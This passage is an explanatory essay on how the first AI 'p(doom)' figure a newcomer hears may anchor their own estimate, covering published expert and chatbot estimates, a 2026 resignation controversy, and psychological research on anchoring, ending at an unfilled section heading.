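# Anchoring on the first AI doom probability a newcomer hears

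## What a doom probability is and how newcomers meet their first one

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In probability theory, P(X) means the chance of an event X. The term began in the rationalist community, which formed online around the forum LessWrong, and reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A person's p(doom) is an opinion expressed as a percentage. Nobody can calculate it from past frequencies, because the event has never happened. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people to give a figure, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

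Many people hear somebody else's p(doom) before they form their own, and this may affect the estimate they reach. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that when people consider a number just before making an estimate, their estimate tends to be closer to that number. They call the number an anchor and the shift an anchoring effect. For a newcomer, meaning someone who had no estimate before hearing another person's, the anchor could be almost any probability, because published figures range from effectively zero to 99.99%.

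### What the number refers to

Two people who both say 10% may be talking about different events. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as Axios points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Even one person's estimates for these events can differ widely. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of extinction at around 25% if misaligned AI systems seize power, and the expected death toll at about half of all living people. Someone who accepts that 25% and thinks a takeover is 20% likely should think extinction by that route is 5% likely (0.20 × 0.25), and could honestly give either 20% or 5% as a p(doom). The 25% is a rough guess, and others think a takeover would very probably kill everyone.

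These distinctions tend to get lost when estimates reach the public. In a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that range as his estimate of the chance of human extinction. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar range for a different outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His estimate covers failures of the AI itself and also harm from people, organisations and states, which a speaker who counts only rogue AI leaves out.

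Most of the famous figures also lack a time limit. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put it at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the median was 2% by 2100. A newcomer could therefore hear 1%, 2% or 10% from the same survey, depending on which date and scenario a headline writer picks.

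A single word can also make a question conditional. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 60% and still have an overall p(doom) of 10%.

Wording can even push answers in an illogical direction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recounts a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median answer was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly severe outcome, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. However, different respondents answered the two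 questions, and people favour round numbers, so a modest difference between the two groups would be enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

### The resignation post of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a long post on X. Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The passages that news outlets quoted contain no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, replied that Coxon was correct and gave a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) has the fullest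 version of the exchange.

Coxon's post gave a time limit of about 2030, and Hubinger's gave 2036. The Axios report opened with a warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade", and a reader who combined the two posts would remember 10% by 2030, which neither researcher wrote. "Over 10%" is also a minimum, consistent with a private estimate of 11% or 60%, so somebody who remembers it as "10%" has kept only the lower bound. Other qualifications were repeated less often than the number. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", as GDN Online reported, and did not explain how future systems might wipe people out.

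Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, 2026), a huge audience for the subject. Jan Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI, which made a similar complaint, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in two days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). One person can load a post many times, but even after a heavy discount for repeat views, the number of readers is very large.

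Nobody directly measured how many of them were newcomers. The closest evidence is a repeated survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which asks about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% mentioned AI or something like it unprompted. The share was 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest round, in 2026. The organisers call the method rough, and a person can have an opinion on AI risk without listing it in their top three. Still, the results suggest that most Americans were not yet familiar with the idea of AI causing human extinction, and people unfamiliar with an idea rarely have a probability for it.

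Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Coxon had left two months before any Anthropic equity vested, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed, which counts against the marketing theory. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport took the estimate as sincere and was appalled, as the title of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* shows. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had asked for an international treaty on superintelligence.

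This may have been partly because insiders and newcomers understood the same figure differently. Axios suggested that inside an AI company, 10% can express deep uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A passenger who hears the same figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety will want to get off the plane. If so, newcomers picked up both a number and a meaning its author may not have intended, and correcting the number later would not automatically correct the meaning.

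This reach is not evidence for the 10%. Lichtenberg makes the point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones. A newcomer who saw the figure forty times that week was mostly seeing one person's judgement repeated.

### What else a newcomer could have heard

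The first probability a newcomer hears depends greatly on who gives it, as the estimates below show. The researchers' answers come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reanalyses a 2023 survey. The 2022 figures come from a forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Months of debate barely changed either group's forecasts. Hinton's latest statement is from Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and the summary of Yann LeCun's view is from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

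| Whose estimate | Date | Probability | Outcome and time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | quoted 2026 | 99.99% | existential catastrophe, no limit | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, early writer on AI risk | quoted 2025 | over 95% | extinction after loss of control, no limit | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly", no limit | Axios |
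| Elon Musk | quoted 2026 | about 20% | "doom", not specified further | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | human extinction, no limit | Semafor |
| AI experts, median | mid-2026 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
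| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no limit | Kauk |
| Specialists in AI risk, median | 2022 | 3% | AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | Karger and colleagues |
| Superforecasters, median | 2022 | 0.38% | the same | Karger and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | quoted 2025 | effectively zero | existential catastrophe, no limit | Field |

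Even a single row can give newcomers different first numbers. The 2023 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean; the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist can accurately report either average. In the tournament, the specialists' median was 3% for AI killing nearly everyone and 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and about 2.1%. People who cite "the tournament's estimate" often mean the specialists' 3% and leave out the superforecasters' figure, which is about eight times lower.

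Field's survey of 111 AI experts suggests that the spread reflects two camps more than noise around a sensible middle. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The exact gaps deserve little weight, because the sample contained only about ten safety researchers and only a tenth of the people Field approached replied. But if the camps are real, the first number a newcomer hears usually comes from one of them and reflects its assumptions.

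The word "catastrophe" causes even more trouble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's responses in between. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel gave at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

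That forecast is less alarming than it looks beside Hubinger's 10%, because its bar for catastrophe is much lower. A catastrophic outcome in this study meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be terrible, but that is about one person in 8,000, and a very expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anybody. The catastrophe in the Forecasting Research Institute's question would kill more than 800 million people. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its account of the Delphi results with a "one-in-five chance" of harm that "could kill millions", and gave the financial threshold only further down. A newcomer who stopped at the first sentence could easily have mistaken the 20% for a p(doom).

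The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much milder AI-driven event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public gave it 35%.

### The number a chatbot gives

A newcomer today may ask an AI model instead of consulting experts. In November 2026, Kauk put the question from the 2023 researcher survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting. The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers.

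The differences between models were small, but estimates were higher for more expensive models, which tend to be more capable. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Newer models' estimates were no higher than those of older models, but they were closer to one another. Longer reasoning hardly changed the best guess, though it raised the upper end of the models' plausible range.

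So a person who asks several chatbots for a second opinion will probably hear something near 10% each time, twice the median of the human researchers. This agreement adds little independent evidence. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by the developers' training choices. Kauk sees a danger that AI systems will convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans. Someone who got 10% from Hubinger's post and then 10% from a chatbot may count these as two independent estimates, even though both draw largely on the same literature.

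Kauk used a single English prompt that demanded a number, with no web search. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could well offer a range or a list of named people's views instead. The study shows which number people are likely to get if they press for one, but it included no users, so it doesn't show how much weight people give to a machine's p(doom).

### The wheel of fortune

The classic demonstration of anchoring used an obviously irrelevant number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant. The participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at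 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Later researchers turned results of this kind into an anchoring index, which divides the gap between the two groups' median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. Here, estimates rose by about a third of a point for each extra point on the wheel.

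Suppose, for illustration, that the same index applied to p(doom). Newcomers who first heard 99% would then end up about 32 percentage points above those who first heard 10% (0.36 × 89). The difference between newcomers who first heard 10% and those who first heard 5% would be less than two points. If anchoring works like this, extreme first numbers are the ones to worry about.

Two differences make it hard to apply the 0.36 directly to doom probabilities. The question about the United Nations had a correct answer that participants could have looked up, so the experimenters could tell that the wheel was adding error, but nobody can check the probability of human extinction this way. The wheel's number also carried no information, whereas the considered estimate of somebody who studies AI for a living carries some. People may well move further towards that estimate than towards a random number,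 and some of that movement would be sensible learning. A newcomer who goes from no opinion to 8% after reading Hubinger has not obviously made a mistake. It becomes a problem if the same person stays at 8% after also hearing a superforecaster, but would have settled on 1% had they heard the superforecaster first.

Three questions matter for people who came across their first p(doom) in September 2026. How strongly does that number influence their own estimate? How long does the influence last once they have seen how widely experts disagree? Can a deliberate exercise weaken it, such as listing reasons the number may be wrong or starting again from a different number?

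## Why a first number might pull later estimates

Psychologists agree that anchoring happens but disagree about why. A newcomer who hears a first p(doom) may adjust away from it but stop too early, or may think mostly of reasons that fit it. The number may also change how they use percentages without changing what they believe. Or they may be learning from someone who knows more, which is often sensible. These explanations predict different things about how long the number will influence the newcomer and what would weaken its influence.

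### Stopping too early

*Judgment under Uncertainty* explains anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from an initial value, move away from it and stop too soon. They may have worked out that value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody could finish in time, so the students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order.

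The same mistake could distort someone's p(doom) even if they haven't heard anyone else's. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on a single draw from a bag that was half red, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. People seem to start from the 90% and adjust too little for the number of draws. They may therefore overestimate the probability of an AI catastrophe if they think it requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and underestimate it if they think any one of many failures would be enough.

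In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) described adjustment as a loop. A person decides whether the true value is above or below the anchor, moves to a new value in that direction, and checks whether it seems reasonable. If it doesn't, they move again. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich traced the error to this check, because people tend to stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to look for a better one.

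Suppose a newcomer would find any p(doom) between 2% and 30% plausible. According to the insufficient-adjustment theory, they would adjust down from 95% and stop at about 30%, or up from 0.4% and stop at about 2%. But if they started at 10%, they would have no reason to adjust. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack point out in *Anchoring effect* that plausible anchors also influence people, which the theory can hardly explain if no adjustment takes place.

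Another difficulty is that paying people for accuracy usually doesn't reduce anchoring, although it should make them search for longer. Simmons and colleagues argue that people often don't know whether the right answer is above or below the anchor. Someone who is asked how many hairs a buffalo has, after considering 500,000, might guess 520,000. If offered money for accuracy, they may worry that they went the wrong way and move back towards 500,000. When participants knew the direction, motivation to be accurate moved their estimates further from the anchor. If this applies to p(doom), thinking harder should help a newcomer who has heard 99%, because any large correction has to be downwards. It may do little for one who has heard 10%, because a large correction could go either way.

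The evidence for adjustment is mixed. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found signs of it only when people had come up with the starting value themselves. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists one failed replication of their 2006 experiments and one with mixed results.

In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested whether people in a hurry stay closer to an anchor, as they should if moving away from it takes time. Across four studies with 898 participants, people in a hurry did not stay closer. One study found strong anchoring on questions such as the top speed of a house cat, but it was no stronger among people who answered in about 4 seconds than among those who took about 10. The researchers think the current version of the insufficient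 adjustment model should be discarded, though they still expect some other model of adjustment to succeed.

### Remembering the reasons that fit

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, called selective accessibility. When people compare a quantity with an anchor, they first test whether the two could be equal, searching their memory for facts that fit. Asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the United Nations, they might recall that Africa is a huge continent. Those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate, so the estimate ends up too close to 65%.

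Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for these facts directly. Participants judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then tried to recognise words on a screen as quickly as possible. Those who had considered the high price were faster with words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those who had considered the low price with words such as "VW". In another experiment, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate influenced estimates of its width much less than estimates of its height, which suggests that the number alone does not explain the effect.

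On this theory, a newcomer who hears 95% and wonders whether it could be right will think of AI systems that deceive their developers and companies that race each other. One who hears 0.4% will think of failed predictions of doom and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Both may know all of this, but they will have different parts of it in mind when they make their own estimates.

Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, derived a remedy from a similar theory. They asked some participants to think of ways the thing they were judging differed from the anchor, and this reduced anchoring. Asking for similarities had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of them. Similarly, in an older experiment they cite, people became less overconfident about their trivia answers when they had to give reasons they might be wrong, but not when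 they had to give reasons they might be right.

Chapman and Johnson also found that anchoring was stronger when people had first listed features of what they were judging, perhaps because this gave them more material to select from. So reading a lot about AI risk might not protect a newcomer from the first number, unless the reading includes reasons to doubt that number.

Researchers disagree about whether selective accessibility is real. Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified. A reviewer on PREreview (2026) agrees but co-wrote the Röseler paper, so the review is not independent support. The 2026 experiment *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also favours adjustment and random noise over selective accessibility. However, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue from people's eye movements in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*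 that both processes occur. The two processes are compatible because, as Simmons and colleagues note, a person can recall a biased set of facts and also stop adjusting too early.

### Using the percentage scale differently

In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that an anchor may change how people use a scale without changing what they believe about the thing they are judging. They called this scale distortion. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, explains it with the Eiffel Tower. To someone who has just considered 800 metres, lower values seem small, so they choose a larger number to express the height they have in mind. Similarly, 10% may sound mild to someone who has just heard 99%. If they think a catastrophe is unlikely but worrying, they might say 20% instead of 5% without being any more worried than before.

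If this were the main cause of anchoring, other numbers on the same scale should quickly override the anchor. Bahník had 512 people compare 13 lengths, heights and distances with random numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres. After all the comparisons, they estimated the 13 values in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Moving from the lowest possible anchor to the highest still raised the average estimate by about 234 metres. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect.

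Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, reached the same conclusion by asking about the probability of a recession, a question much closer to p(doom). Random anchors still had a detectable influence about nine days later, but they had no effect on unrelated estimates in the same survey, such as how well the flu vaccine works. The persistence is the better argument, because Mochon and Frederick's theory wouldn't predict an effect on vaccine estimates either. They had already limited it to similar things, since estimating a raccoon's weight first affects people's estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight first does not.

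In the recession study, the anchor's effect spread to a related belief. Each point that the anchor added to the estimated chance of a recession added about half a point to the estimated chance of rising national unemployment. This matters because scale distortion would be fairly harmless if it only changed the numbers people state. The study still doesn't show that an anchor changes what people do, because participants made no real decisions, as the reviewer on PREreview pointed out.

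### Learning from someone who knows more

In ordinary conversation, people usually mention a number because they think it is relevant, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners rely on this. Mussweiler and colleagues describe how this could produce anchoring. Participants who expect an experimenter to be informative may assume that the right answer is near the number in the question. Experimenters choose the number by spinning a wheel or rolling dice to rule out this explanation.

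Some evidence suggests that people care where a number comes from. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results, found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was random. But people also follow numbers from sources who know little about the question. In an experiment that Mussweiler and colleagues describe, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience decided the sentence in a rape case. A computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 months or 12 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. The student's opinion was hardly evidence about the right sentence, so it is hard to defend the judges' response as learning.

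Hubinger's 10% is different because it comes from someone who studies the problem professionally. A newcomer who moves towards it may be treating it like a doctor's estimate of their chances in surgery.

### What the explanations predict for a doom estimate

Suppose a newcomer hears 95%, and a month later somebody asks for their own p(doom). If the cause was insufficient adjustment, the effect should last only if they remember the 95% or the answer they reached from it, because otherwise they will start from somewhere else. If it was selective accessibility, the effect should fade gradually, but it could outlast their memory of the number if they still remember, for example, a vivid story about an AI that escapes from its developers. If it was scale distortion, the effect should disappear once they have thought about a few other probabilities of a similar kind. If they learned something from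 an expert, the effect should last as long as they remember what they learned, although they ought to trust the number less if they have forgotten who gave it.

Suppose a newcomer hears 95% first, then 10%, 5% and 0.4%. Scale distortion would give the most recent number the most influence, so the 0.4% should pull their answer down. With insufficient adjustment, the 95% will keep some influence if they start from their current estimate and move too little towards each new number. If they start afresh from each new number, the 0.4% will have the most influence.

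Selective accessibility is harder to apply, because it predicts that the newcomer will test each new number and recall reasons that fit it. The 95% would keep an advantage only if the newcomer didn't take the later numbers seriously, which could easily happen. Chapman and Johnson describe evidence that people dismiss implausible anchors quickly, without recalling much relevant information. A newcomer who has settled on 40% might reject 0.4% at a glance. Someone who was simply learning would weigh all four numbers by how much they trusted the sources, whatever the order. So none of the four explanations implies by itself that the first number will keep extra influence. Each needs a further assumption about how people handle later numbers.

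Looking for reasons the first number might be wrong is most likely to help if selective accessibility is right, because it supplies facts the newcomer failed to recall. If people adjust too little, these reasons could still help by showing them which way to move or by ruling out part of the range they find plausible. If the first number distorts the scale people answer on, the reasons would not correct it, though they might change the underlying belief. In each case the exercise is clearer for 95% than for 10%, because there are good reasons why 10% might be too low as well as too high.

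If the newcomer was learning from an expert, the exercise could do harm. In two minutes, most people will come up with something like "we could just switch it off", which anyone who studies AI risk has already considered. Someone who lowers their estimate for that reason is counting it twice, because the expert already took it into account.

### Telling bias from learning

An expert's estimate is evidence, so how far a newcomer moves towards it does not show whether they are biased. This limits what the usual anchoring experiment can show about p(doom). If one group hears a pessimistic expert and another hears an optimistic one, their estimates should differ because they have different evidence.

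Giving a number extra weight because it came first is much harder to justify. Whether someone meets Hubinger or a superforecaster first depends on what their social media feed happens to show them, which has nothing to do with who is right. A fairer test is to give two groups the same estimates, with the same information about the sources, in opposite orders. If their final answers differ on average, there is an order effect, and at least one group has responded to something that isn't evidence. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* uses the term "primacy effect" for the tendency to give early information more weight, and treats it as a simpler idea that only partly explains anchoring.

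The test can miss biases that affect both groups equally. If all the estimates come from pessimists, both groups' final answers may be too high, regardless of the order in which they see the estimates.

The order in which a newcomer hears estimates shouldn't matter, but later sources deserve less weight if they merely repeat earlier ones, as with the many repetitions of Hubinger's 10%. They deserve less weight because they copied the number, not because they came later. A newcomer who first heard the 10% from a friend and later traced it to Hubinger's post should reach the same estimate as one who read the post first.

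### How much the order could matter

This calculation shows how much extra weight on the first number could change a final estimate. It uses four estimates similar to those of Yudkowsky, Hubinger, the median AI researcher and the median superforecaster: 95%, 10%, 5% and 0.4%. The real estimates covered different outcomes and time limits, but the calculation assumes they all refer to the same event.

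Averaging the percentages gives 27.6%, but differences between small probabilities barely affect this average. Replacing 0.4% with 0.004% would lower it by only 0.1 points, although the second probability is a hundred times smaller. Log-odds treat such differences more evenly. For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 5% and 95% are equally far from 0 on opposite sides.

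With equal weights, the average of the four log-odds is:

(2.94 − 2.20 − 2.94 − 5.52) / 4 = −1.93

Converted back into a probability, this is about 13%. Now suppose the reader gives half the weight to whichever number they heard first, and the other three share the other half. For someone who heard 95% first:

(1/2 × 2.94) + (1/6 × (−2.20 − 2.94 − 5.52)) ≈ −0.30

This corresponds to about 42%. The table gives the result for each possible first number.

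| First number heard | Odds | Log-odds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 42% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | 12% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 | 9% |
| 0.4% | 1 to 249 | −5.52 | 4% |

All four readers have heard the same estimates, but one ends up with a p(doom) ten times as high as another's. The weights are invented to show the mechanism, and real readers may give the first number much less than half the weight. Equal weights are not necessarily right, since a reader could have good reasons to trust some sources more than others. With these weights, an extreme first number pulls a reader far from the equal-weight answer, but a reader who first heard 10% ends up within about a percentage point of it because 10% was already close to the middle of the group.

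The choice of sources can matter as much as their order. If Yampolskiy's 99.99% replaced the 95%, the equal-weight answer would rise from 13% to 41%, because averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to near-certain estimates. Repetition can have a similar effect. A reader might hear the 95% from three people who are all repeating Yudkowsky. If the reader counts these as three independent estimates alongside the other three, they will also arrive at 42%, even without giving extra weight to the first number they heard.

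## Experiments on how strongly a number moves an estimate

The closest precedent for p(doom) is a set of surveys about nuclear war. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes giving several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. One group first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. Another group answered the same question about 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their own best estimate, and a third group gave an estimate without seeing a number first.

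In every version, people who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the group with no anchor, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. The results didn't differ significantly between people who estimated the chance that a war would happen and people who estimated the chance that it wouldn't. Most earlier experiments had used trivia, so Plous chose nuclear war, which most people in the 1980s had already thought about and cared about a great deal. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about war seemed to protect participants from anchoring.

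These respondents were not newcomers, and many of them probably had at least a rough estimate before the survey, but a number with no named source still moved it. The effect could be larger on newcomers to AI risk because people with no estimate of their own have less to weigh against the number. The comparison with the third group also shows that anchors can move estimates up or down. A newcomer's estimate may end up too low if the first number they hear is a superforecaster's 0.4%, or too high if it is Yudkowsky's.

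Plous also warns that people can anchor an audience on a number by arguing against it. In 1986 a guest columnist in the New York Times argued that a missile defence able to stop 99% of Soviet weapons might not be good enough. Plous thinks the column may have given readers the impression that such defences would be 99% effective. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who spends an article mocking a p(doom) of 99% could raise readers' estimates. This is a conjecture from the survey results, because nobody measured what the column's readers believed.

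Plous calls the effect on nuclear war estimates strong, but the chapter gives no group averages. Experiments in medicine help show how far such anchors can move a probability.

### The same anchors in medicine

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, also used anchors of 1% and 90%. In their first experiment, HIV-positive patients imagined that a condom had broken during sex and estimated the chance that their partner would become infected. In the second, family doctors in Iowa read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain and a mild fever. Her test results were mixed, and the doctors estimated the chance that she had a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in the lung.

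| Who made the estimate | Anchors | Average estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV-positive patients | 1% and 90% | 43% and 64% | 0.24 |
| Family doctors | 1% and 90% | 23% and 53% | 0.34 |

The index here uses averages instead of medians. A number that contained no information about the patient more than doubled the doctors' estimates. The doctors may not be more suggestible than the patients, since the two groups answered different questions and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the patients' answers contained more random error.

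10% and 99% are 89 points apart, as are these anchors. If newcomers responded to a p(doom) as the patients and doctors did, those who first heard 99% would give estimates 21 to 30 points higher than those who first heard 10%. The wheel of fortune experiment implies a similar gap of 32 points.

Scrutiny didn't reduce the anchor's effect. The researchers told some of the doctors that a patient advocacy group would review their answers, and asked these doctors to justify them in writing. Their estimates averaged 21% after the low anchor and 54% after the high one, compared with 24% and 53% for the other doctors.

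The doctors' treatment plans, however, were no more aggressive after the high anchor. This is surprising because doctors who gave higher probabilities tended to choose more aggressive treatment. The correlation was about 0.51 between anchor and estimate, and about 0.33 between estimate and treatment. If the anchor had influenced treatment through the estimate, its correlation with treatment should have been roughly 0.17 (0.51 × 0.33), but it was −0.01. The anchor had no clear effect on the patients' recommendations to their partners either.

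Brewer and colleagues suspect that two effects cancelled out. Considering 90% may have brought to mind reasons to suspect an embolism, but it may also have made a doctor's own estimate of 50% feel low by comparison. The second effect depends on scale distortion, which did badly in the later experiments on lengths and recessions. The journal's editor offered the simpler explanation that doctors who worry a lot may both give higher probabilities and treat more aggressively, in which case changing the probability would not change the treatment.

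An anchor could add 20 points to somebody's p(doom) without making them any more likely to change career or write to a politician, but anchors can also affect what people do. Plous describes work by Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake in which arbitrary anchors changed how well people expected to do at problem-solving tasks, and these expectations affected how long they kept trying.

### The average across fifty years

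Anchoring experiments have covered prices, temperatures, prison sentences and much else, so combining them requires a common unit. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* uses Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

g ≈ (average estimate after the high anchor − average estimate after the low anchor) / standard deviation within the groups

Of the 2,601 results in the meta-analysis, 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one, and the average effect is g = 0.825. The exact formula for g includes a small correction for studies with few participants. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 80% of the people who saw the high anchor will give an estimate above the low-anchor group's average, compared with 50% if there were no anchoring.

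Converting g into percentage points requires knowing how widely people's estimates vary. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the standard deviation of p(doom) was 23 points. If newcomers varied as much, a g of 0.825 would mean a gap of about 19 points (0.825 × 23) between the average estimates of those who heard a high number and those who heard a low one. This is only a rough guide, partly because most p(doom) estimates are low and a few are very high, so the average could move much more than the typical person's estimate.

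The experiments also differ a lot from one another. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, is about 94%. The narrow 95% confidence interval for g, from 0.765 to 0.884, is for the average of all these experiments, so a single experiment on p(doom) could easily produce an effect half or twice as large.

Publication bias could have inflated the average. Researchers may not publish studies that find no anchoring, or may report only the questions on which it appeared. The meta-analysis found extensive bias of this kind, but the effect was still large after correction. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. Statistical corrections require assumptions about unreported results, and they are less reliable when studies differ as much as these do. But the evidence for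 anchoring doesn't depend on these corrections, because the effect also appears in experiments whose researchers committed to their methods in advance.

In an experiment reported in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (2024), Holm, Samahita and colleagues asked 732 people online how likely they thought various possible answers were, not just for their best guess. Anchors changed the average of these beliefs and how spread out and lopsided they were. If p(doom) behaves similarly, the first number a newcomer hears may affect both their own estimate and which other estimates they are willing to take seriously.

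### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

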